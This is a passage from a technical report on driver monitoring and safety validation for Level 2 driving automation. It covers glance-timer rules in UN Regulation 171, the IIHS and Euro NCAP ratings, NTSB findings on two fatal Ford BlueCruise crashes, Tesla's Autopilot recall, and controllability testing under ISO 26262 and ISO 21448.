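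A shorter limit would help only in some emergencies. In the example of the stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, a two-second limit would leave the driver 78 metres. Hard braking from 130 kilometres per hour takes about 93 metres, not counting reaction time, so the driver couldn't stop before the lorry but might be able to steer around it or hit it more slowly.

The best limit at low speed is less obvious. Under the 01 series' hands-free rule, a driver may look away for five seconds at 60 kilometres per hour, covering 83 metres, and for 3.5 seconds at 130, covering 126 metres. Allowing more time at the lower speed makes sense on a highway, the only place where that rule applies. But the general five-second limit also applies to hands-on systems in cities, where a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 69 metres in that time and may pass a crossing or a parked van that hides a child. Mütze criticises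 the EU's distraction rule for the same reason, since it allows six seconds between 20 and 50 kilometres per hour. UNECE's members have since adopted an international regulation based on that EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

A single-glance timer also misses repeated glances. People often read a long message in pieces, looking up briefly between sentences. A driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and then up for half a second has eyes off the road 89 percent of the time without any single glance reaching five seconds. The original UN text counts a return of as little as 200 milliseconds as renewed attention if the situation allows it. It calls for manufacturers to deal with repeated glances but doesn't specify how. The 01 series has a stricter rule on looking away again, but it applies only after a first warning.

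A cumulative timer adds up the glances away from the road. If it allows ten seconds of looking away in any thirty, it will warn this driver after 11 seconds. But attentive drivers also look in many directions, especially at junctions, so the system has to distinguish a look at a cyclist from a look at a shop window. A car that uses both timers detects both patterns, but it also has more chances to give a false warning.

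### False alarms

Suppose a monitor gives one false warning an hour, and the driver has one dangerous lapse every 10 hours. Even if the monitor detects every lapse, 10 of every 11 warnings are false. A person driving 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles per hour would get 400 false warnings and 40 useful ones. That driver may well learn to silence the warning without checking the road, as some owners learn the timing of reminders.

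Shortening the glance limit causes more false alarms unless the sensors also improve, because ordinary looks at mirrors and side roads begin to reach the limit. Lockouts make each false alarm more serious, since a driver whose glasses confuse the camera could lose the feature for half an hour despite doing nothing wrong. A quiet early warning that grows stronger only if the driver stays inattentive makes false alarms less annoying. Manufacturers can also tolerate more false alarms where failing to detect inattention would be most dangerous, for example just before the car turns across oncoming traffic.

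### Hands on the wheel or hands free

Keeping hands on the wheel shortens the last stage of an intervention, the movement itself, but does not ensure that the driver intervenes, as the crashes on Victor and colleagues' test track showed. Drivers can also hold the wheel while looking away from the road, so the older hands-on systems that monitored only the wheel were weak.

Some manufacturers introduced hands-free systems in North America while international rules still required hands on the wheel, according to the *ADAS user attentiveness report*, an evidence review published by the University of Leeds. A hands-free car with a good camera may supervise its driver better than a hands-on car without one. For this reason, the 01 series requires the car to ask drivers sooner to look at the road when their hands are off the wheel at highway speeds. The car must also ask them to put their hands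 back on the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a limit it can foresee. For limits it can't foresee that early, the manufacturer must show that the driver can still control the situation.

ETSC objects less to drivers taking their hands off the wheel than to the impression the system gives them. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, it argues that an ordinary person will see very little difference between a hands-free Level 2 car that changes lanes by itself and a Level 3 car, although only the Level 3 car takes over responsibility for the driving. Norway's representative at UNECE raised a similar worry about the 02 series in January 2026. He welcomed the improved monitoring but thought that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

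At the same meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier series were safe enough and whether anyone had evaluated them before expanding the rules. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from any country. Neither reply answered China's question. The safety of a new use, even a reasonable one, depends on how well drivers supervise the existing uses, and GlobalAutoRegs' record of the discussion contains no mention of a study of that supervision.

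GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* summarises a May 2026 proposal to extend hands-free driving to "highway-like roads", which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 kilometres per hour, a physical barrier between directions and no junctions or marked crossings at road level. Unlike highways, these roads do not prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. The proposal would add a test of whether the car can detect a moving bicycle, but the test does not measure whether a driver with free hands would notice if the car failed to detect a cyclist.

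### Sunglasses, darkness and privacy

The camera can work in the dark because the car supplies the infrared light. Many sunglasses let infrared through, even when the lenses look black, but others block it. Low sun can produce reflections that hide the pupils. Hats, heavy eyelids and an unusual seating position also cause difficulties. Mütze notes that it remains uncertain how well monitors work across the whole population and in different conditions.

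UN Regulation 171 does not let a system start unless it can monitor the driver. If the camera temporarily cannot check the driver's eyes during the drive, the system may continue but must not take the car out of its lane. It then has to rely on head pose and the steering wheel to monitor the driver. A cautious hands-free design would ask the driver to hold the wheel until the camera recovers, and would explain why.

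A camera that tracks the driver's eyes also records the driver's face, and perhaps passengers. The car can limit the intrusion by processing the images on board, deleting them, and keeping only a result such as "looking down for 2.4 seconds". But after a crash the driver may dispute that result, and without the images nobody can check whether the monitor was right. Keeping a short recording around warnings and crashes is a reasonable compromise if the owner knows who can see it. UNECE requires manufacturers to explain to drivers how privacy is managed, free of charge and in non-technical language.

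### How IIHS and Euro NCAP test the safeguards

UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to document a system's driver monitoring and warnings and demonstrate them to the approval authority, which passes or fails the system. Consumer tests grade systems instead, which gives manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum requirements.

IIHS published its protocol for partial automation in March 2024. For a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hand position, give visual and audible alerts when the driver's attention leaves the road, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The protocol also includes rules meant to keep the driver from becoming passive. The driver must start or confirm every automated lane change, the car must not move off by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away, and the lane centring must not discourage the driver from steering. The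 automation must not work above 80 miles per hour, or with automatic emergency braking or lane departure protection switched off.

None of the first 14 systems that IIHS rated earned a good overall grade. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows five of them.

| System and model years | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
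|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate, 2022–24 | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise, 2023–24 | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link, 2023–24 | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2021–24 | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), 2021–23 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

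A system's overall grade doesn't show how well it monitors drivers. BlueCruise and Ford's simpler hands-on system got the best marks for driver monitoring but were rated poor overall, with poor marks for safety features. Super Cruise got the only good mark for emergency procedures and a poor one for monitoring. The grades also apply only to the cars and software tested. The Tesla version dates from 2023, before several changes to how the company checks drivers' attention, so its grade is weak evidence about a Tesla sold in late 2026.

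Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, assesses driver monitoring in every car, with or without Level 2 features. Its 2023 procedure used both kinds of timer: a car had to detect a single look away of three seconds or more, and repeated looks that added up to ten seconds within thirty. The procedure also covered phone use, drowsiness, microsleeps and sleep. Manufacturers supplied evidence that the monitor worked with different people and eyewear and in different light, and testers checked a sample of cases in the car. The 2026 procedure gives more credit to systems that track the head and eyes continuously. It also adds signs of impairment by alcohol or drugs, and rewards cars that make their safety systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted, or that stop safely when the driver does not respond.

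A car that meets the UN rules can therefore fall short in either test. A system that changes lanes without confirmation may be legal under the 01 series but can't earn a good IIHS rating, and a monitor that waits five seconds would fail Euro NCAP's three-second criterion. Both programmes test whether the car responds correctly when a driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. Neither tests how an ordinary owner who has had the car for months responds when the system fails without warning, so a high score is good evidence that the monitor works but only indirect evidence that the driver will catch the car's mistakes.

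## What crashes reveal about driver monitoring

Consumer tests can show whether a monitor warns a driver who looks away, and crash investigations can sometimes show what the driver did after the warning, when the car also failed to react to something in its path. The most detailed public example is a pair of crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates serious accidents but can't regulate, used the cars' recordings to reconstruct both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). In each crash, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free at night hit a stationary vehicle without braking or swerving. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

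### Twelve seconds of clear road in San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, a man was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. His car was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and a Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes. Hard braking from his speed takes about 80 metres, so he could have waited nine seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

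Ford's monitor warned drivers who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. It issued alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look returned to the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively.

Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds could reset the timer. The monitor therefore classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he watched the road for only one of those five seconds. Each of his glances at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum for in-car devices, but he hardly looked at the road between them. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

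The NTSB sensibly wants monitors to add up repeated glances away from the road, but that might not have prevented this crash. Euro NCAP's ten-second limit on repeated glances, for example, resets after a two-second look at the road. If the driver looked up for two full seconds after the last alert, the new count could have reached only about five seconds before he hit the Honda. The published data don't show how long he looked up. A stronger response to the second alert might have helped more. That alert came only 21 seconds after the first, but the car repeated the first step of its warning sequence.

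### A phone above the steering wheel in Philadelphia

Eight days later, a 23-year-old woman drove through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

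| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 min 43 s | BlueCruise comes on in its hands-on mode |
| 1 min 26 s | BlueCruise changes to hands-free mode |
| 26 s | Alert for looking away from the road |
| 23 s | Eyes on the road |
| Last 5 s | Gaze on the windscreen throughout, with high confidence |
| 2 s | Cabin photograph of the driver holding a dark object, probably a phone |
| 0.4 s | First detection of a stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead |
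| Last 0.2 s | Software requests a collision warning |

The monitor's camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't see a phone held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators put another driver in the same model of car, matched the woman's position and had him look at a phone held in that space. The monitor consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that she could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

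The experiment does not prove that she was reading the phone. Phone records ruled out a call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. She had also been drinking, and a drunk driver may look at the road without noticing what is there.

The NTSB partly blames the driver's reliance on the automation. That finding seems weaker here than in San Antonio, because investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The car had also been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half, so a gradual loss of vigilance during automated driving is an unlikely explanation.

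The effect of her speed is clearer. A driver could see the Elantra from at least 160 metres away if nothing blocked the view. At 72 mph, that left her about 2.6 seconds to begin braking hard and still stop in time, compared with 6.5 seconds at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them. The BlueCruise module stored only two seconds of data from before the impact, so the NTSB couldn't determine when that car moved aside. If it moved late, the driver faced something like the suddenly revealed obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiment, although at a much higher speed.

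### Why neither car braked

Each car had two systems that could have slowed it. Cruise control manages speed in ordinary driving, and automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is close. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this rule.

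Between 65 mph and BlueCruise's hands-free limit of 80 mph, the cruise control would not slow for a stationary car. Ford's reason was that, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. This is a real trade-off, but drivers could still take their hands off the wheel at those speeds.

Emergency braking was supposed to be the backup, but it required a confidence score of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, based on combined camera and radar data. In the Philadelphia crash, the score stayed at 0. The camera detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the radar alone probably detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact. The collision warning came too late to help, if it sounded at all.

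Less is known about the San Antonio crash, because the module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but the police filmed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. Data from another module showed that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it.

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. No leading test required this when Ford built these cars. American tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP's tests went up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, an American rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to apply the brakes at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that braked just early enough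 to stop from 62 mph would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74 mph, which would have greatly reduced the risk of death.

### Probable causes and alcohol

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond to a Honda stopped in a traffic lane. It attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The Honda's position contributed to the crash, as did the automation's failure to detect and respond to the car. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. This may explain why he had stopped in the lane, but investigators could not establish the reason. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver.

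In Philadelphia, alcohol impaired the Ford driver herself. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The agency concluded that she failed to respond because she was impaired and distracted, probably by her phone, and that the distraction stemmed from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it.

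Her speed also contributed, and so did the way Ford combined BlueCruise with its speed control. The car could read speed-limit signs and adjust its cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without this function. Even with it on, a driver could set a speed 20 mph above the limit, so the car could still have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

Ford designed the monitor to detect distraction, not drunkenness or sleepiness. A separate Ford feature looks for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work while the automation is steering. The NTSB repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drivers impaired by alcohol. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

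### The recommendations to Ford and the government

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to keep such glances short. It also recommended that BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on, and that its speed control allow less speeding. Both recommendations apply to new vehicles, so Ford could follow them fully without changing the cars already on the road.

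NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require every new Level 2 car to have similar monitoring, keep standard records of what the automation was doing, and automatically report crashes to the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do.

In a letter of 14 April, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to say by 13 July what it had done or intended to do. Ford's explanations in the investigation report came before that request. In them, Ford mainly defends its caution about false braking, which it considers consistent with the rest of the industry, and doesn't commit to either change.

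### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Concern about weak monitoring long predates BlueCruise. Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, monitored drivers through steering-wheel torque. The first fatal crash under partial automation that the NTSB investigated involved a Tesla using Autopilot in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

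NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars. The alleged defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, rather than a problem with how well the cars steered. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall.

Tesla's remedy was a wireless software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering feature on and off, and added checks for its use away from highways. Repeated inattention would lead to a lockout.

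NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, which should usually be long enough for an attentive driver to react.

The agency immediately opened a review of whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had also crashed and its first tests had raised concerns. In May 2024 it asked Tesla about 20 crashes of updated cars. It also asked why some changes required the owner's consent and why drivers could reverse them. The review was still open in 2025, more than a year after the update.

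The 20 crashes justified a review, but they don't prove that the remedy failed. Some crashes are likely in a fleet of 2 million cars even if the remedy improved safety. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, adjusted for roads and drivers. Data on whether drivers reacted differently to the new alerts would also help.

### Reports of sleeping drivers

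In 2026 a congressman wrote to NHTSA about drivers whom other people had filmed apparently asleep in moving cars. Such videos are a good reason to investigate, but a video taken from outside the car may not prove that the driver was asleep. It also can't show which system was on, what the monitor registered, how long the driver's eyes had been closed or whether an alert was sounding.

The San Antonio crash shows that a single image of a driver can mislead. Two seconds before impact, the cabin camera photographed the Ford driver with his head near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He could be mistaken for someone dozing off, but the gaze data put his eyes on the centre screen at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

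In October 2026, another driver was reportedly asleep when their car collided with a police car in Fairfield, California. The crash resembles the collisions with emergency vehicles that led to the Autopilot investigation, but the similarity does not establish its cause. An account from the scene is not enough to confirm that the driver was asleep, that the automation was on at impact or that the monitor had failed. Investigators would need to compare the car's recordings with other evidence to confirm any of these points.

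Failing to detect a sleeping driver would be a more serious monitoring failure than failing to detect one who checks a map. Sleep lasts longer than a glance, and closed eyes are easier to distinguish from normal driving, at least when the camera has a clear view. If recordings showed that a driver had slept for a minute without a warning, the time a system reasonably allows for looking at mirrors could not explain the delay.

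### When the driver has overridden the system

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows why an initial report that the automation was engaged does not establish the cause. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system. In an override, the driver's input, such as pressing the accelerator, takes precedence over the automation's. That input may then have caused the crash, rather than an automation error that the driver failed to correct.

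Ford's recordings can easily be misread because they store the cruise control's status separately from the driver's override. Cruise control may be recorded as active while the driver is controlling the speed. The Philadelphia recording contains such an override, but it appears 0.2 seconds after the impact, so it can't have caused the crash.

Crash databases can also be misleading. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. A driver who took control 20 seconds before the crash and then made a mistake would be in the same database as one who never noticed a stopped car. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the exact order of the driver's inputs, the automation's commands and the impact.

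### Three faults with different remedies

A monitor may fail to detect inattention, detect it too late, or detect it in time but give a warning that has no lasting effect. In both Ford crashes, the monitor failed to detect inattention, but for different reasons. In Philadelphia, the phone was outside the camera's view, so Ford would need a camera with a better view or software that recognises the posture of someone holding a phone. In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's glances well enough, but the software applied a lenient rule to them. Ford could change that rule, which is usually easier than adding a camera.

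The last alerts came 8 and 26 seconds before impact, so neither crash is a clear case of late detection. Late detection would have mattered in San Antonio if the Honda had been about 270 metres closer. The car would then have hit the Honda just as the second alert sounded, after the driver had been looking away for at least five seconds. A shorter time limit addresses late detection but also produces more false alarms.

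The warnings in both cars worked only briefly. The San Antonio driver looked up and then went back to the screen. In Philadelphia, the monitor registered the driver's eyes on the road three seconds after the alert, and the crash came 23 seconds later. A louder alert might not have helped, since both drivers apparently responded to the one they got. A short lockout after repeated alerts might have done more in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, there was only one recorded alert, and a lockout would have left a drunk driver driving without the automation.

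### What these crashes cannot show about frequency

The NTSB chose to investigate these crashes because they were serious and could offer lessons about automation. The crashes show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it does. Drivers who responded to a warning in time to avoid a crash don't appear in crash files, so the files can't show what share of lapses monitors catch.

The count of crashes is incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total for all manufacturers. Of Tesla's reports, 83 percent came from data the cars sent wirelessly. Ford had not designed its wireless data programmes to find such crashes, and they didn't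 transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The gap between the two companies therefore depends partly on how they learn of crashes, as well as on how many cars they have on the road and how people use them.

An alert shortly before a crash is also weaker evidence of unusual danger than it appears. A study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, found that drivers using a hands-on Level 2 system received an initial warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. At 60 mph, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so if the warnings were evenly spaced, drivers would have received one in the previous 30 seconds about a sixth of the time, even on trips without a crash. This figure does not apply directly to the two Fords, because warnings about gaze may be rarer. To learn whether an alert signals unusual danger, researchers would have to compare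 the minutes before crashes with minutes of ordinary driving on similar roads.

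## Testing a supervised system before release

Before selling a supervised system, a manufacturer should know how often the system makes errors and whether ordinary drivers can correct them. Test mileage alone can't answer either question, because the worst failures may be millions of miles apart. Engineers therefore try to predict what could go wrong and test for it.

### From design domain to safety case

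Engineers developing a hands-free highway system first define its operational design domain, such as divided highways at up to 130 kilometres per hour, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. They also establish which of these limits the car can detect. UNECE requires the manufacturer to document any limit the system can't detect and justify why the system is still safe.

The engineers then list hazards. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), they take each function in turn and ask what would happen if the car did it too much, too little, too late or in the wrong direction. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), they draw the driver, the automation and the vehicle as a control loop and look for commands that would be dangerous even if no part had broken. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) used both methods.

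*Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) bases its analysis on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The project was for six carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota. The report sets out constraints to stop each dangerous command from causing a collision, and condenses them into safety principles for the driver, the automation or the vehicle itself. At higher levels of automation, more of the principles apply to the automation, so the driver has the most responsibility at Level 2.

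Each hazard should lead to a testable requirement. For example, a tester can check that no single fault makes the car accelerate sideways at more than 1 metre per second squared, but "the car must not swerve" is too vague to test.

Simulation usually comes next, because it costs little and nobody gets hurt. Engineers run the software alone, then connect the car's actual computer to a simulated road, and sometimes put a person at a simulated wheel. As in counterfactual replay, the results depend on how realistic the simulated sensors and people are. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) includes a checklist in which a driver's response to a takeover request is in time if it takes less than 1.77 seconds. A silent failure produces no request, so testers of a Level 2 system have to time the response from another point, such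 as when the hazard becomes visible.

Engineers check the simulation against a real car on a test track, using soft dummies as obstacles. They then test the car on public roads, where it encounters situations that nobody thought to simulate. When the car behaves unexpectedly, the engineers add the case to their hazard list and return to the simulator.

Finally, the company assembles a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence. The main claim might be that the system creates no unreasonable risk on the highways where it is designed to operate. One supporting claim would be that steering faults are very rare, and another that drivers correct the errors that remain. The company lists each test result under the claim it supports, so a critic can challenge a specific part of the argument.

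In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) want companies to back claims about a driverless car's fallback system by stating the conditions, the definition of failure, the sample size and a confidence limit. They would also compare the performance intended in the design with the performance achieved in tests. At Level 2 the fallback is the human driver, so claims about the driver should meet the same standard.

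### Broken parts and inadequate designs

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that sends the wrong steering angle or a computer that freezes. ISO 21448, known as *safety of the intended functionality* or SOTIF, covers a system that works as designed but isn't safe enough.

ISO (2022) distinguishes insufficient specification, such as engineers never considering horizontal traffic lights, from insufficient performance, such as a camera failing to make out a stop sign behind a hedge. An engineer looking only for malfunctions would also have found nothing wrong with Ford's rule that cruise control should not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed.

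Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions, such as low sun or faded lane markings, that trigger dangerous behaviour. They improve the design to handle the dangerous scenarios they know about, and test widely to find others. Some will always remain unknown, and the company has to decide how much risk to accept and justify that decision.

### How controllability lowers the demands on the machine

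Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and *controllability*, the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which governs how rigorously the company must develop the part. The table covers a hazard that could kill and can arise in everyday driving.

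| Controllability class | Drivers who can avoid harm | Level required | Limit on dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Under 90% | D | 1 per 100 million hours |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C | 1 per 10 million hours |
| C1 | 99% or more | B | 1 per 10 million hours (recommended) |
| C0 | Practically all | None | None |

A company that claims 90 percent of drivers can correct a fault may use hardware that fails ten times as often as would otherwise be allowed. This is reasonable if the claim is true, since a fault that the driver corrects does no harm. But the classes assume an attentive driver, and partial automation can make drivers less attentive. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, writes that automation challenges human control "as a primary basis for hazard mitigation".

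These limits apply only to malfunctions. The Tesla volunteers recorded a critical disengagement about every 65 hours, roughly 150,000 times the hardware failure rate allowed by the C2 limit. Most of what a supervisor corrects must therefore be inadequate design, for which ISO 21448 has no comparable scale.

### Worked example: steering towards the next lane

Suppose a fault makes the car steer left on a highway. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so a centred car has 0.8 metres on each side. A similar car centred in the next lane is 1.6 metres away.

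Let the fault accelerate the car sideways at *a*, and let the driver begin to correct it after *t* seconds with an opposite acceleration *b*. The car moves sideways by

d = ½at² × (1 + a/b)

The term ½at² is the distance the car drifts before the driver acts. Multiplying it by a/b gives the further distance the car moves sideways while the driver cancels its sideways speed. With a firm correction of 3 metres per second squared, the driver has the following times to act.

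| Sideways acceleration from the fault | Time to stay in the lane | Time to miss the other car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |

At 108 kilometres per hour, a few degrees of steering-wheel movement are enough to produce a lateral acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The calculation slightly overstates how quickly the fault moves the car and how quickly the driver can correct it, because steering takes a moment to build up in both cases.

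Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested hands-free driving for BMW in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Twenty people drove hands-free on a highway in Phoenix at about 65 to 70 miles per hour. A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat, with pedals and within reach of the wheel. The safety driver twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. The car gave a warning the first time but not the second.

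Drivers reacted 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the sideways movement began, and more slowly without the warning. By the formula, the slowest of them would drift about 1.4 metres under a fault of 1 metre per second squared, crossing the line but just missing the other car. At 2 metres per second squared, they would drift 3.4 metres and hit it. The controllability claim therefore depends on how hard the car can steer.

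Limiting the steering force may leave the car with too little for a sharp bend or an emergency. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Pan, 2020) reports a simulator study of 48 people. Automation that resisted the driver's hands more strongly led to fewer collisions when it steered correctly, but more when it was faulty.

Witt and colleagues concluded that attentive drivers could control both drifts. No participant crashed or lost control, although several put a wheel over the line. The safety driver never had to act before the participant, but sometimes helped to steady the car after a strong correction. The conditions were favourable, because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no vehicle was in the way. The silent drift also always came after one with a warning, so it was not a complete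 surprise.

How often drivers watch the road could determine a fault's controllability class. Suppose drivers watched the road 89 percent of the time, as Tesla owners did in one study, and caught every fault while watching but none while looking away. Then 89 percent of drivers would control a given fault, just short of the share required for class C2. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a distracted driver may feel the car move, but we can't measure by how much in a trial that excludes distracted drivers.

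### How many drivers a controllability test needs

According to the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) from EUCAR, the European carmakers' research association, three European research projects between 1998 and 2008 led to an earlier code of practice for driver assistance. Under that earlier code, a company may conclude that 85 percent of all drivers can control a situation if all 20 drivers in a representative sample do so. If the true share were only 85 percent, the probability that all 20 would succeed is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent.

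By the same reasoning, a company needs 29 successes out of 29 to support a success rate of 90 percent. Twenty successes may be enough evidence about a fault that occurs once in 10 million hours, but they are far too few for a car that fails critically every 5,000 miles and whose driver must miss fewer than one failure in 100.

In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich showed that a trial of 39 people can still refute a claim. At Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, he had the participants follow a car around a track for half an hour at up to 60 kilometres per hour, 20 using Tesla's Autopilot and 19 driving the same model by hand. The car in front then swerved about one second before it would have hit a stationary dummy. Three of the Autopilot users hit the dummy, and none of the manual drivers did.

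The difference in collisions could be due to chance. But the code requires all participants to avoid a collision, so Autopilot failed. Half of its users came within one second of a collision, compared with none of the manual drivers. The manual group is the best feature of the design because it shows that people could handle the situation when they were driving. Nobody in either group had used such a system before, so the trial doesn't measure how long-term owners would respond.

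A convincing test of the steering claim would combine the two designs. The company would recruit ordinary owners who had used the system for weeks, hide the purpose of the trial, and trigger one silent steering fault per person on a closed road, in some cases while the driver was glancing at the screen. It would set the pass criterion beforehand, such as a sideways movement of less than 1.6 metres, and repeat the trial with people driving manually. It could claim class C1 after 299 successes and no failures, but three failures among the first 20 drivers would make even C2 hard to defend.

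### The validation pillars of UN Regulation 171

UNECE combines several kinds of evidence because no authority can test every situation. *From UN R79 to UN R171* (Flix, Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo, 2026) places UN R171 between the older rules for driver assistance and the rules for automated vehicles. The table covers the pillars in the regulation's original text.

| Pillar | Can catch | Can miss |
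|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | A company that doesn't track faults, control changes or check suppliers | A poor design from a well-run company |
| Document review | Overlooked hazards and weak reasoning | Hazards that neither the company nor the reviewer imagined |
| Track tests | A car that performs worse than its maker declared | Rare errors, and lapses by customers |
| Public-road tests | Awkward behaviour and confusing warnings in real traffic | Dangerous situations that testers won't stage among other road users |
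| In-service data | Crash patterns that appear only in a large fleet | Errors that drivers correct |

The document review covers the subjects of both ISO standards. UNECE requires the authority to check that the manufacturer has considered malfunctions, dangerous behaviour without any fault, foreseeable misuse and cyber-attacks. The authority must also simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system, but not in several at once, so this check won't reveal how failures combine.

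In many track tests, the authority checks what the manufacturer has declared. For example, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which its system avoids hitting a stationary car on a highway, and testers test the system at that speed. A low declared speed therefore does not automatically fail the system, although the authority may still object to the overall safety argument. In another basic test, a car swerves out of the lane three seconds before it would reach an obstacle, which is three times as long as in Wiggerich's trial. Testers must also try a later swerve.

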